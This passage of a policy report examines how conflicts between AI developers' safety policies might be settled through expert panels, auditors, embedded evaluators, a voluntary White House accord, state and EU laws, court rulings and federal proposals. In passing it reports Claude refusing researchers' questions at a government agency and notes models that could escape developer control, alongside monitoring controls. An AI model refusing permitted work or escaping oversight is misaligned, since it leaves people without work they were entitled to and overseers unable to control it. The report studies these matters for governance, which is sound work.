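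Of the four powers, the panel had only the power to find facts. It couldn't make rules for either company, and the contract determined what followed from its verdict. A company that rejected the verdict would have breached the contract, and the other could have gone to court. The announcement left open who would choose the experts and who would pay them, and in a dispute over that much money, the companies would probably have fought over both.

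The companies have since changed the contract. According to their April 2026 announcement, OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so the panel's verdict would no longer end them. The companies seem to have settled the expensive part of the question with a fixed date instead of expert judgment. The panel may survive for other purposes, such as the rights to research methods.

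Using a date avoids the need to define AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the brain. A system might do most paid work better than people do and still lack a cognitive ability that every child has. Two experts who accepted the same test results but used different definitions would then disagree about whether the system was AGI, and more results wouldn't help. The parties therefore have to agree on the definition before they appoint the panel.

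### What a panel can and can't settle

Several of the disputes over AI safety policies involve a question that a panel could have answered in a few days, such as which model Google was running in Deep Think. Another such question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, although without a robust test, a panel might have had to report that it couldn't tell.

Testing could not have shown a panel whether a model with High cyber capability ought to have safeguards against misalignment, because that depends on how much risk people should accept and who should bear it. In the earlier example with two triggers, a restricted release added $10 million of expected harm a year. Experts can check that figure, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether it is too much.

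Questions about what a rule means are harder to assign to the right body. In the dispute over Deep Think, a panel could have measured the increase in performance but would have needed a standard for deciding whether it was "material". If the parties let the panel interpret the rule, they should choose at least one member who is good at interpreting rules and give the panel any earlier decisions in which the company applied the same wording.

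How useful the answer is depends largely on how the question is worded. Experts who are asked "Is the model safe?" may end up choosing between the two policies. The parties should instead ask a factual question, such as "Did the model complete the 32-step network attack in at least two of ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each?" They should also write down what each answer will lead to before they hear it, because otherwise the losing party will say the question was the wrong one.

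The experts' independence matters more than their number. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they learned the same flawed method, the majority is right no more often than any one of them. Two companies will probably get a more independent panel if each appoints one expert and those two choose the third than if they recruit all three from one laboratory.

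### Auditors and the policies they check

Like an expert panel, an auditor finds facts, but usually about a company's conduct over months rather than a single question. Two companies can use auditors to check whether each follows its own rules. Whether an audit helps with a conflict between those rules depends mostly on what the auditor compares the conduct with.

Suppose company A promises ten safeguards in its policy and keeps nine, while company B promises three and keeps them all. An auditor who judges each company against its own policy will report one failure at A and none at B, although A has three times as many safeguards in place. If customers and journalists read only the audit summary, B will look better, and A will have a reason to shorten its policy before the next audit.

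An auditor who applies a common standard avoids this problem. If the standard lists six safeguards, the auditor can report how many of them each company has. But somebody has to write the standard first, so the planned authority's role in certifying auditors could matter more than its own tests. Certification would help little if it covered only auditors' qualifications and let each company choose its own standard.

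Auditing a company against its own policy can also leave the hardest question, what the policy means, to the company. The release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed an audit under OpenAI's reading of its framework but might have failed under the critics' reading. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor interpret the policy or require the auditor to report the result under both readings.

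Access limits what an auditor can find. The disputed requirement in that case concerned large-scale use inside OpenAI, so an auditor who saw only the public model could have learned almost nothing about it. The auditor would have needed records of internal use, the dates when safeguards took effect, and permission to question the staff who ran them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period, would have more of this access. An ordinary evaluator may receive a model for a few weeks before its release. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to admitting embedded evaluators and that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

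An embedded evaluator at Google could have looked up which model was running in Deep Think. They could also notice problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as a team using an unreleased model before its safeguards are ready. But an evaluator who spends a year with the same engineers may begin to see delays as the engineers do, and may hesitate to embarrass them. Replacing evaluators regularly would reduce this risk but lose some of what they had learned.

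What follows from a bad finding depends on who hears about it.

| The evaluator reports to | What that recipient can do |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's safety staff | Fix the problem, or argue for a fix |
| An independent committee of the board | Question the executives and press them to act |
| A partner with a stricter policy | Refuse the model or leave the joint project |
| A standards body | Compare companies, and punish one if it has that power |
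| The public | Complain, buy elsewhere or press for a law |

A partner in a dispute should ask to be on this list. If the evaluator reports only to the developer, the partner has to rely on the developer's account of the findings. The developer can protect its trade secrets by letting the partner see only the findings on the disputed clause.

The developer can normally end an embedded evaluator's access, so it can punish the evaluator for a finding it dislikes. This would be harder to do quietly if the contract ran for a fixed period and required both sides to announce publicly if it ended early, though not necessarily why.

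### Who should pay the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to please it. Good evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

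Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which had the most effect. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model is misaligned, and an inspector who rechecks that judgment may get no clear answer. But the auditors were biased because the companies they examined chose and paid them, and that reason applies equally to AI.

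An AI standards authority could collect fees from developers, assign auditors to them, and pay the auditors from those fees. Two companies can do the same on a small scale by each paying half the auditor's fee in advance and agreeing that neither may dismiss the auditor without the other's consent.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that relies heavily on auditors. Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a step towards a self-regulation standard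 and in many ways a positive one, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Each company promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. The company first sets up controls that monitor its models during training and use, including some to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team then checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

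The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Each company designs its own controls, so the auditor judges them by what that company intended. Suppose one company ends a test whenever a model tries to reach the internet, while another records the attempt and lets the test continue. If each company's system works reliably, both companies pass, and a partner that has to work with both still faces two different rules.

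The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could later give them a common measure. So far they have agreed mainly on dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), agreed on the following schedule.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
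| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The last item is weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting by then. The order is also awkward, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and a company may choose its auditor before either of them knows what the auditor will check. A careful company would hire the auditor for the first year only and let the board committee choose the next one, since the committee has less reason to want a lenient auditor.

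The accord gives nobody power over both companies in a disagreement. The auditor finds facts about one company, and the board committee can press that company's executives for changes. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The overseer could become an informal arbiter, since a company might ask them to pressure a partner, but neither company would know what rules the overseer would apply.

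The quoted text sets no penalty for ignoring the accord. A signatory that dropped out would still have to explain itself to the administration that froze Anthropic's models in June, which may be a stronger deterrent than the document. That deterrent is also unpredictable and depends on how much whoever is president cares.

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, so a repeat of the GPT-4 test in India would involve one company that had signed it and one that hadn't.

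### Will the largest companies write the rules?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has the same worry about an antitrust waiver, and accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, The Straits Times reports, but objects to who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect. This is known as capture, in which a body meant to control an industry comes to serve its largest firms.

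This can happen through fees. Suppose an authority costs $100 million a year and has ten members, three with revenue of $50 billion each and seven with $200 million each. If all ten pay the same, each owes $10 million, which is 0.02% of a large company's revenue and 5% of a small one's. If they pay in proportion to revenue, the small companies owe very little, but the three large ones provide about 99% of the budget, and any one of them could remove a third of it by leaving.

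Members could reduce that threat by paying several years in advance, or the authority could keep a reserve large enough to survive the loss of one big member. FINRA has less of this problem because a broker can't leave and keep its customers.

To guard against capture, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority and a seat for open-source developers. How well this works depends on who appoints the independent members. According to The Information, a working group of the founding companies has been considering candidates for chief executive. Even if the founders choose the first one, they could leave the next appointment to the independent members and give themselves no veto.

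Companies can also gain an advantage through the choice of tests. A developer that has used a test internally for two years knows what scores well on it, while a newcomer first sees it when the result counts. The authority could commission new tests from outsiders, keep part of them secret from all companies, and publish the reasons for each threshold so that excluded companies can challenge them.

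Gomez's objection applies more strongly to the reported plan than to Hassabis's original one, which included public supervision. It also isn't a rejection of common standards. In November 2026, Cohere signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and six other companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Six governments also signed, but the US and China did not.

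Google and Meta hadn't signed the Paris call either when BetaKit reported on it. So Google and Cohere have each agreed to work with others on standards, but in different groups, and neither group would cover a dispute between them. It is also unclear how anyone will enforce the Paris commitments.

### Models that anyone can download

Hassabis wants the same rules for all frontier models, whether their developers keep the weights private or publish them. He warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber abilities and pose far more serious biological and nuclear threats. He also expected risks from the large laboratories' more powerful private models, so his argument isn't only about competitors who publish their weights.

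The same rules would still affect the two kinds of developer differently. A company that serves its model through its own website can release it with extra monitoring and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so the authority would probably insist on stricter evidence before release. That is reasonable where the danger is severe, but developers of open models may fail far more often even if their models are no more capable.

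A seat on the board lets these developers take part in decisions, but they can still be outvoted. A published list of the evidence required for an open model, agreed before any particular model is under review, would protect them more. Developers below the frontier benchmarks would be exempt, and the authority should announce any change to the benchmarks early enough for a small team to plan for it.

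The authority would also struggle to reach foreign developers. An American self-regulator can't compel a Chinese company to submit a model, and even a US law that kept the model off the American market couldn't stop people from downloading it. If only American developers of open models obeyed, the rules would burden them while leaving similar models available from abroad. This weakens the case for rules meant to keep an ability from becoming available anywhere. Foreign developers are less of a problem for a distributor, which can refuse to host an untested model wherever its developer is based.

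### Where Meta, Nvidia and Musk stand

Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord but aren't among the reported founders of the standards authority. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the laboratories' technology, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He was supporting checks that Meta runs or commissions itself, so his statement doesn't show that Meta would let a body founded by three rivals delay one of its models.

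Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed two weeks after calling predictions of AI catastrophe irresponsible and saying the idea that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, so it would lose business in a slowdown, but that doesn't make Huang wrong. One reply is that a testing body would gather the evidence he finds missing. Someone who doubts that AI could cause human extinction can still want a check on models that have already broken into other companies' systems.

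Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, backed Amodei's call in September to slow AI development and then signed the accord. His support for a slowdown makes him a more likely member of a standards authority than Huang, but it doesn't commit xAI to anyone else's thresholds. Because the scope of xAI's honesty limit was disputed, an authority that included xAI would need the power to decide what its own rules cover.

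If these companies stay out, the authority can't settle their conflicts with members. It might make these conflicts harder to resolve, because a member bound by a common rule can no longer compromise with an outsider on that point. Members could agree in advance which of the authority's rules a member may relax in joint work with a non-member, and who has to approve it.

### Rules without sanctions

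Critics of self-regulation doubt that companies will keep promises when nobody can punish them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told WBOI that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, according to Stan.

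Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Defenders can also argue that voluntary rules are quicker to introduce and easier to correct than laws. The companies acknowledged that laws might follow, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

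The critics have the better argument if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting whatever the others do, because so far neither the accord nor the reported authority includes penalties for breaking promises. An honest auditor may be all the developers need in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if the others will. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what the developers want than about auditors.

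The companies could show what they want without waiting for a law by posting a bond like the one suggested for the registry of plans. A member of the authority would lose its bond if an independent panel found that it had broken the common rules by releasing a model.

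## Settling it through legislation, regulators and courts

A state can bind a company without its consent, which no contract or industry body can do. But most AI safety laws so far require each company to follow its own policy, so they don't settle a conflict between two policies.

### Laws that enforce each company's own policy

Suppose a law requires every AI company to publish and follow a safety policy. In the search-engine example, only the developer's policy requires a review, so the distributor can start its trial without breaking the law, and the developer gains no new authority to stop the trial.

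Suppose the law forbids testing a new model on more than 1,000 members of the public until an independent reviewer has approved it. This rule binds both companies, so they can only argue about what it means. A minimum requirement removes less of the conflict. If the law requires a ten-day review and the developer wants thirty days, the companies can still disagree about the other twenty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, enforces each company's own policy by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations in training. These developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death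 or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act works much the same way but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a common rule. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out cyber attacks, as Anthropic's scaling policy does. But each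 signatory defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, so two signatories can disagree about whether the same risk is acceptable.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it enforces | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Common duties, with risk levels that the developer sets |
| Who interprets it | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The European Commission, then the EU's Court of Justice |
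| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can therefore tell two companies that one of them has set the wrong limit, which nobody in California can do unless that company has broken its own framework.

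These laws have had little time to work. New York's isn't in force yet, and the Commission could not fine a developer under these provisions before August 2026. In California, the allegation that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no known public ruling.

### What changes when a policy becomes enforceable

Legal force gives a company a reason to be careful about what it promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework for California's law and kept their older policies alongside it. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic now has one document for the law and another "for real". A company could answer that its voluntary policy goes further than the law and that it doesn't want to be fined for falling short of its more ambitious commitments. A partner should still ask which document the state can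 enforce before relying on either.

Legal force can also make a compromise harder. Without SB 53, a developer could quietly let a distributor skip a review. If the framework it filed under the law requires that review, the developer must either find an exception in the text or amend the framework and publish the amendment, with its reasons, within 30 days. Someone negotiating an exception for a launch should therefore raise it weeks earlier than they would have before the law.

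Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, notes that several state laws require companies to describe their safety practices. Anthropic supported these laws but now thinks transparency alone is not enough.

Two other California bills concern the people who check developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have a defence if sued over harm the model caused. A developer and a distributor would share a standard if they chose the same body, but otherwise their certificates could conflict, and the bodies might compete for customers by being lenient.

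AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. That would help customers avoid unqualified auditors but wouldn't give the auditors a common safety standard to apply. Bills like these change a lot in the legislature, so anyone relying on either should check its current text and status.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

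A government that has no AI safety law may still stop a model with a power that legislators created for another purpose. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

Export controls restrict who abroad can get sensitive technology, in order to protect national security and foreign policy. They don't include a general test of whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. US rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This may help explain how an export order could cut off all access to a model overnight, since a company that can't tell which users are foreigners has to block everyone.

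The export-control statute also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review, so a developer in Anthropic's position has more to gain from negotiating, as Anthropic did, than from suing.

An authority can end one conflict without settling the next. Anthropic got its models back when the controls ended, but the negotiated release set no rule for other developers, and OpenAI had to make its own arrangement over GPT-5.6.

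### Anthropic and the US defence department

Anthropic's other conflict with the government did reach the courts. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Department of Defense. The department later wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic refused to allow two of those uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

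According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. The central question was whether a supplier may forbid its customer from doing something the law allows.

The negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court.

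| | Federal district court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Must the government show bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, by retaliating against Anthropic | No |
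| Result | The court permanently blocked the designation | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but did not let it use a contract dispute to bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

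The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

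The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals, but this didn't change the result.

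The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court read FASCSA as not requiring a bad motive, though the dissenting judge disagreed. The court didn't dispute that the military procurement statute requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none.

Varona (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the appeals court to reconsider. The request was still pending in mid-November, and no later decision is known. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. A contractor that has built Claude into a product for the military may have to remove it, even though Anthropic won in California.

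The two courts ruled on what the government could do to a supplier whose terms it disliked. Neither decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. By then the buyer had largely settled the original conflict, having arranged by May to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

The Pentagon had reason for concern, since a commander can't wait for a supplier's legal team during an operation. That is a good argument for choosing another supplier but a weaker one for punishing the company in its other business, so Lin's distinction makes sense.

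The reasoning in the Washington ruling is more troubling for other developers, because the court treated Anthropic's enforcement of its own safety terms as evidence that the company was a risk. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the court to reconsider, partly on this ground. They warned that developers will stop setting safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. They also pointed out that Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and argued that he hadn't completed the required analysis first. If they are right, the procedure came too late to affect the decision.

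### Federal proposals for stopping a model

In both cases, a government used general powers because it lacked specific ones. Since June, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed several replacements, which differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm from its deployment |
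| Altman's international forum, July 2026 | Nobody directly, but access to technology would depend on following the rules | Standards that the forum sets |
| Anthropic's draft bill, known since early November | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | A foreseeable danger, in the near term, of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion |
| Amodei's essay, 30 November | A government agency | An unacceptable risk, or safeguards that fall short of the model's capabilities |
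| Altman and Brockman's text, 30 November | Nobody named | Progress past a threshold without proven safeguards |

In June, Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and said he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Fines would depend on the developer's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plans differ mainly in what happens after a bad result, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a release. The institute also warns that OpenAI's plan depends on threshold definitions and assessors that mostly don't exist yet. The same warning applies to Anthropic's plan, because an agency that can block a model still needs a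 test for deciding when to block it.

Anthropic's draft bill would put conditions on that power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

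Unlike the suspension in June, this route would force the government to state its reasons and prove them to someone independent. It would also be slower, and a judge who knows little about AI might defer to whichever side has the more convincing experts. The bill would also need to say how likely the harm has to be. Otherwise, a judge could place a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage below the limit by using its expected harm of $500 million, or far above it by using the worst case.

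The bill would help outside evaluators more than commercial partners. Today a developer can release a model despite an evaluator's warning. Under the bill, an evaluator who finds an imminent danger of one of the listed kinds must tell Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce can go to the judge. The distributor in the search-engine example would gain nothing, because disputes about an early trial rarely involve a risk of 50 deaths.

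### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026) asks for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety requirements that rise with a model's capabilities.

The government could now stop a model's training as well as its release. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this "something close to a license to train", because an agency could act without an imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. In September he also considered capping the computing power developers use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer.

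This proposal would do more than the others to settle conflicts between developers' policies. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies currently have different triggers for cyber attack risks. If an agency set one trigger and one standard of protection for both companies, either could still be stricter, but neither could rely on a laxer reading of its own policy. How well this worked would depend largely on whether the agency wrote clear thresholds or merely approved the ones developers proposed.

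The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the limit would apply to models with much greater capabilities, and that the agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own, during which it may still do security and safety research with a model it has judged safe. The gap between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its rivals have no such limit.

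OpenAI published its own text on the same day. In it, the company asks for limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model.

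Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI as admitting that interpreting such standards will require "some degree of judgment". OpenAI does not say whose judgment, so two developers that disagreed about a threshold would be in much the same position as today.

### The objections of David Sacks

David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar" and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, attacked Amodei's plan on the day it appeared. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said Anthropic was lobbying for a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about a hundredth of the computing that goes into the leading models. He argued that such a low cutoff would burden smaller developers and help the rich laboratories. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his example of a startup that adapts a freely available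 model of that size and "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

Anthropic's published framework would probably not cover the startup, because it applies only to companies that pass the computing threshold and also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. Sacks may have seen a version of the bill without that second condition, in which case his objection would be strong. He is also right that the computing threshold by itself is a poor measure of danger, since developers can now get more capability from the same amount of computing. Legislators could answer most of his complaint by keeping the revenue condition and letting an agency adjust the threshold.

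In September, Sacks argued for product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The European Union's new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and don't require an injured person to prove that the software's maker was careless. If a developer's model and a distributor's product cause the same injury, both companies may have to pay. That would give each company a reason to care about the other's safeguards, and might lead them to agree on a policy without a regulator.

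Liability works less well for the largest dangers. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay for at most a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Courts also rule only after the harm has happened. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. He rejects the idea that obeying an AI law should protect a company from lawsuits, which seems right, because a minimum standard can be too low for a particular product.

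Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would set a common rule, though someone would still have to decide which models it covered.

### When state and federal rules differ

Public authorities can disagree about safety rules, just as companies do. In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can therefore settle disagreements between states, but only on questions it has legislated on.

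Legislation, regulators and courts have so far mostly not settled conflicts between AI safety policies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled. Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but states kept passing them.

When Congress does act, it can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose California requires a developer to report an incident within three days and a new federal law allows ten. If the federal law is a floor, the developer still has three days in California. If it is a ceiling, it overrides California's stricter rule, and the developer has ten days everywhere.

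Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. In June, Anthropic's position was that Congress should preempt state rules only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum standard if those laws are stricter. Since the bill was an early private draft, Amodei's essay may reflect a newer position.

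Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress rather than the states to take the lead, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. That reason is strongest for questions such as who may export a model and weaker for incident reports, which a developer can send to several governments without harming anyone's foreign policy.

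Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a House bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A court could easily decide which of two reporting deadlines is stricter. It would struggle if the state law covered models that could automate an attack and the federal law covered models that added a certain amount of harm, because each law would then be stricter for some models. Congress could avoid this problem by listing the state provisions that the bill replaces.

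Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto, so any federal law before 2029 probably needs Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

Until then, developers have to follow several state laws at once. They usually can, because the laws differ mostly in strictness. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and California's usual one, though California requires emergencies to be reported within 24 hours. Illinois has taken up its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and each additional law makes it more likely that two will define an incident differently.

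### States with no superior

Two countries can also give a company conflicting orders. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. If the US had placed export controls on that model, as it did with Fable 5, the developer could break American law by giving European officials access and European law by refusing. No court has authority over both governments, so the developer would have to ask one of them for an exception or stop selling the model in Europe.

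The US and China have even less in common to build on. In July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks impartially and bring together governments and independent experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that take part and follow the rules would get access to AI technology.

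This resembles the Montreal Protocol, whose members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. The threat of exclusion works on a country that needs the technology and can't build it. It could therefore work on many smaller countries but much less well on China, which has its own developers and might not join a US-led body.

In September, OpenAI called for compatible methods of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Two governments could then keep their own rules, and each could at least tell whether a model had crossed the other's threshold. But they would have to share results that they may consider military secrets.

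So far, the two countries have agreed to something more modest. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China. If a model escaped in one country, its government could use the hotline to tell the other, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the hotline wouldn't give them a way to decide which country's safeguards were too weak.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety and keep American export controls on chips. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Only the first reason depends on what China does, so his answer would show how much an agreement with China could change.

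## Acting alone when nobody settles it

When two companies can't agree, haven't accepted an outside body to decide for them, and can't point to a law that answers their question, each still controls its own conduct. It can keep a stricter rule on its own, withhold something the other company needs, publish the disagreement, or make a commitment and invite others to match it.

### What each step costs and when it works

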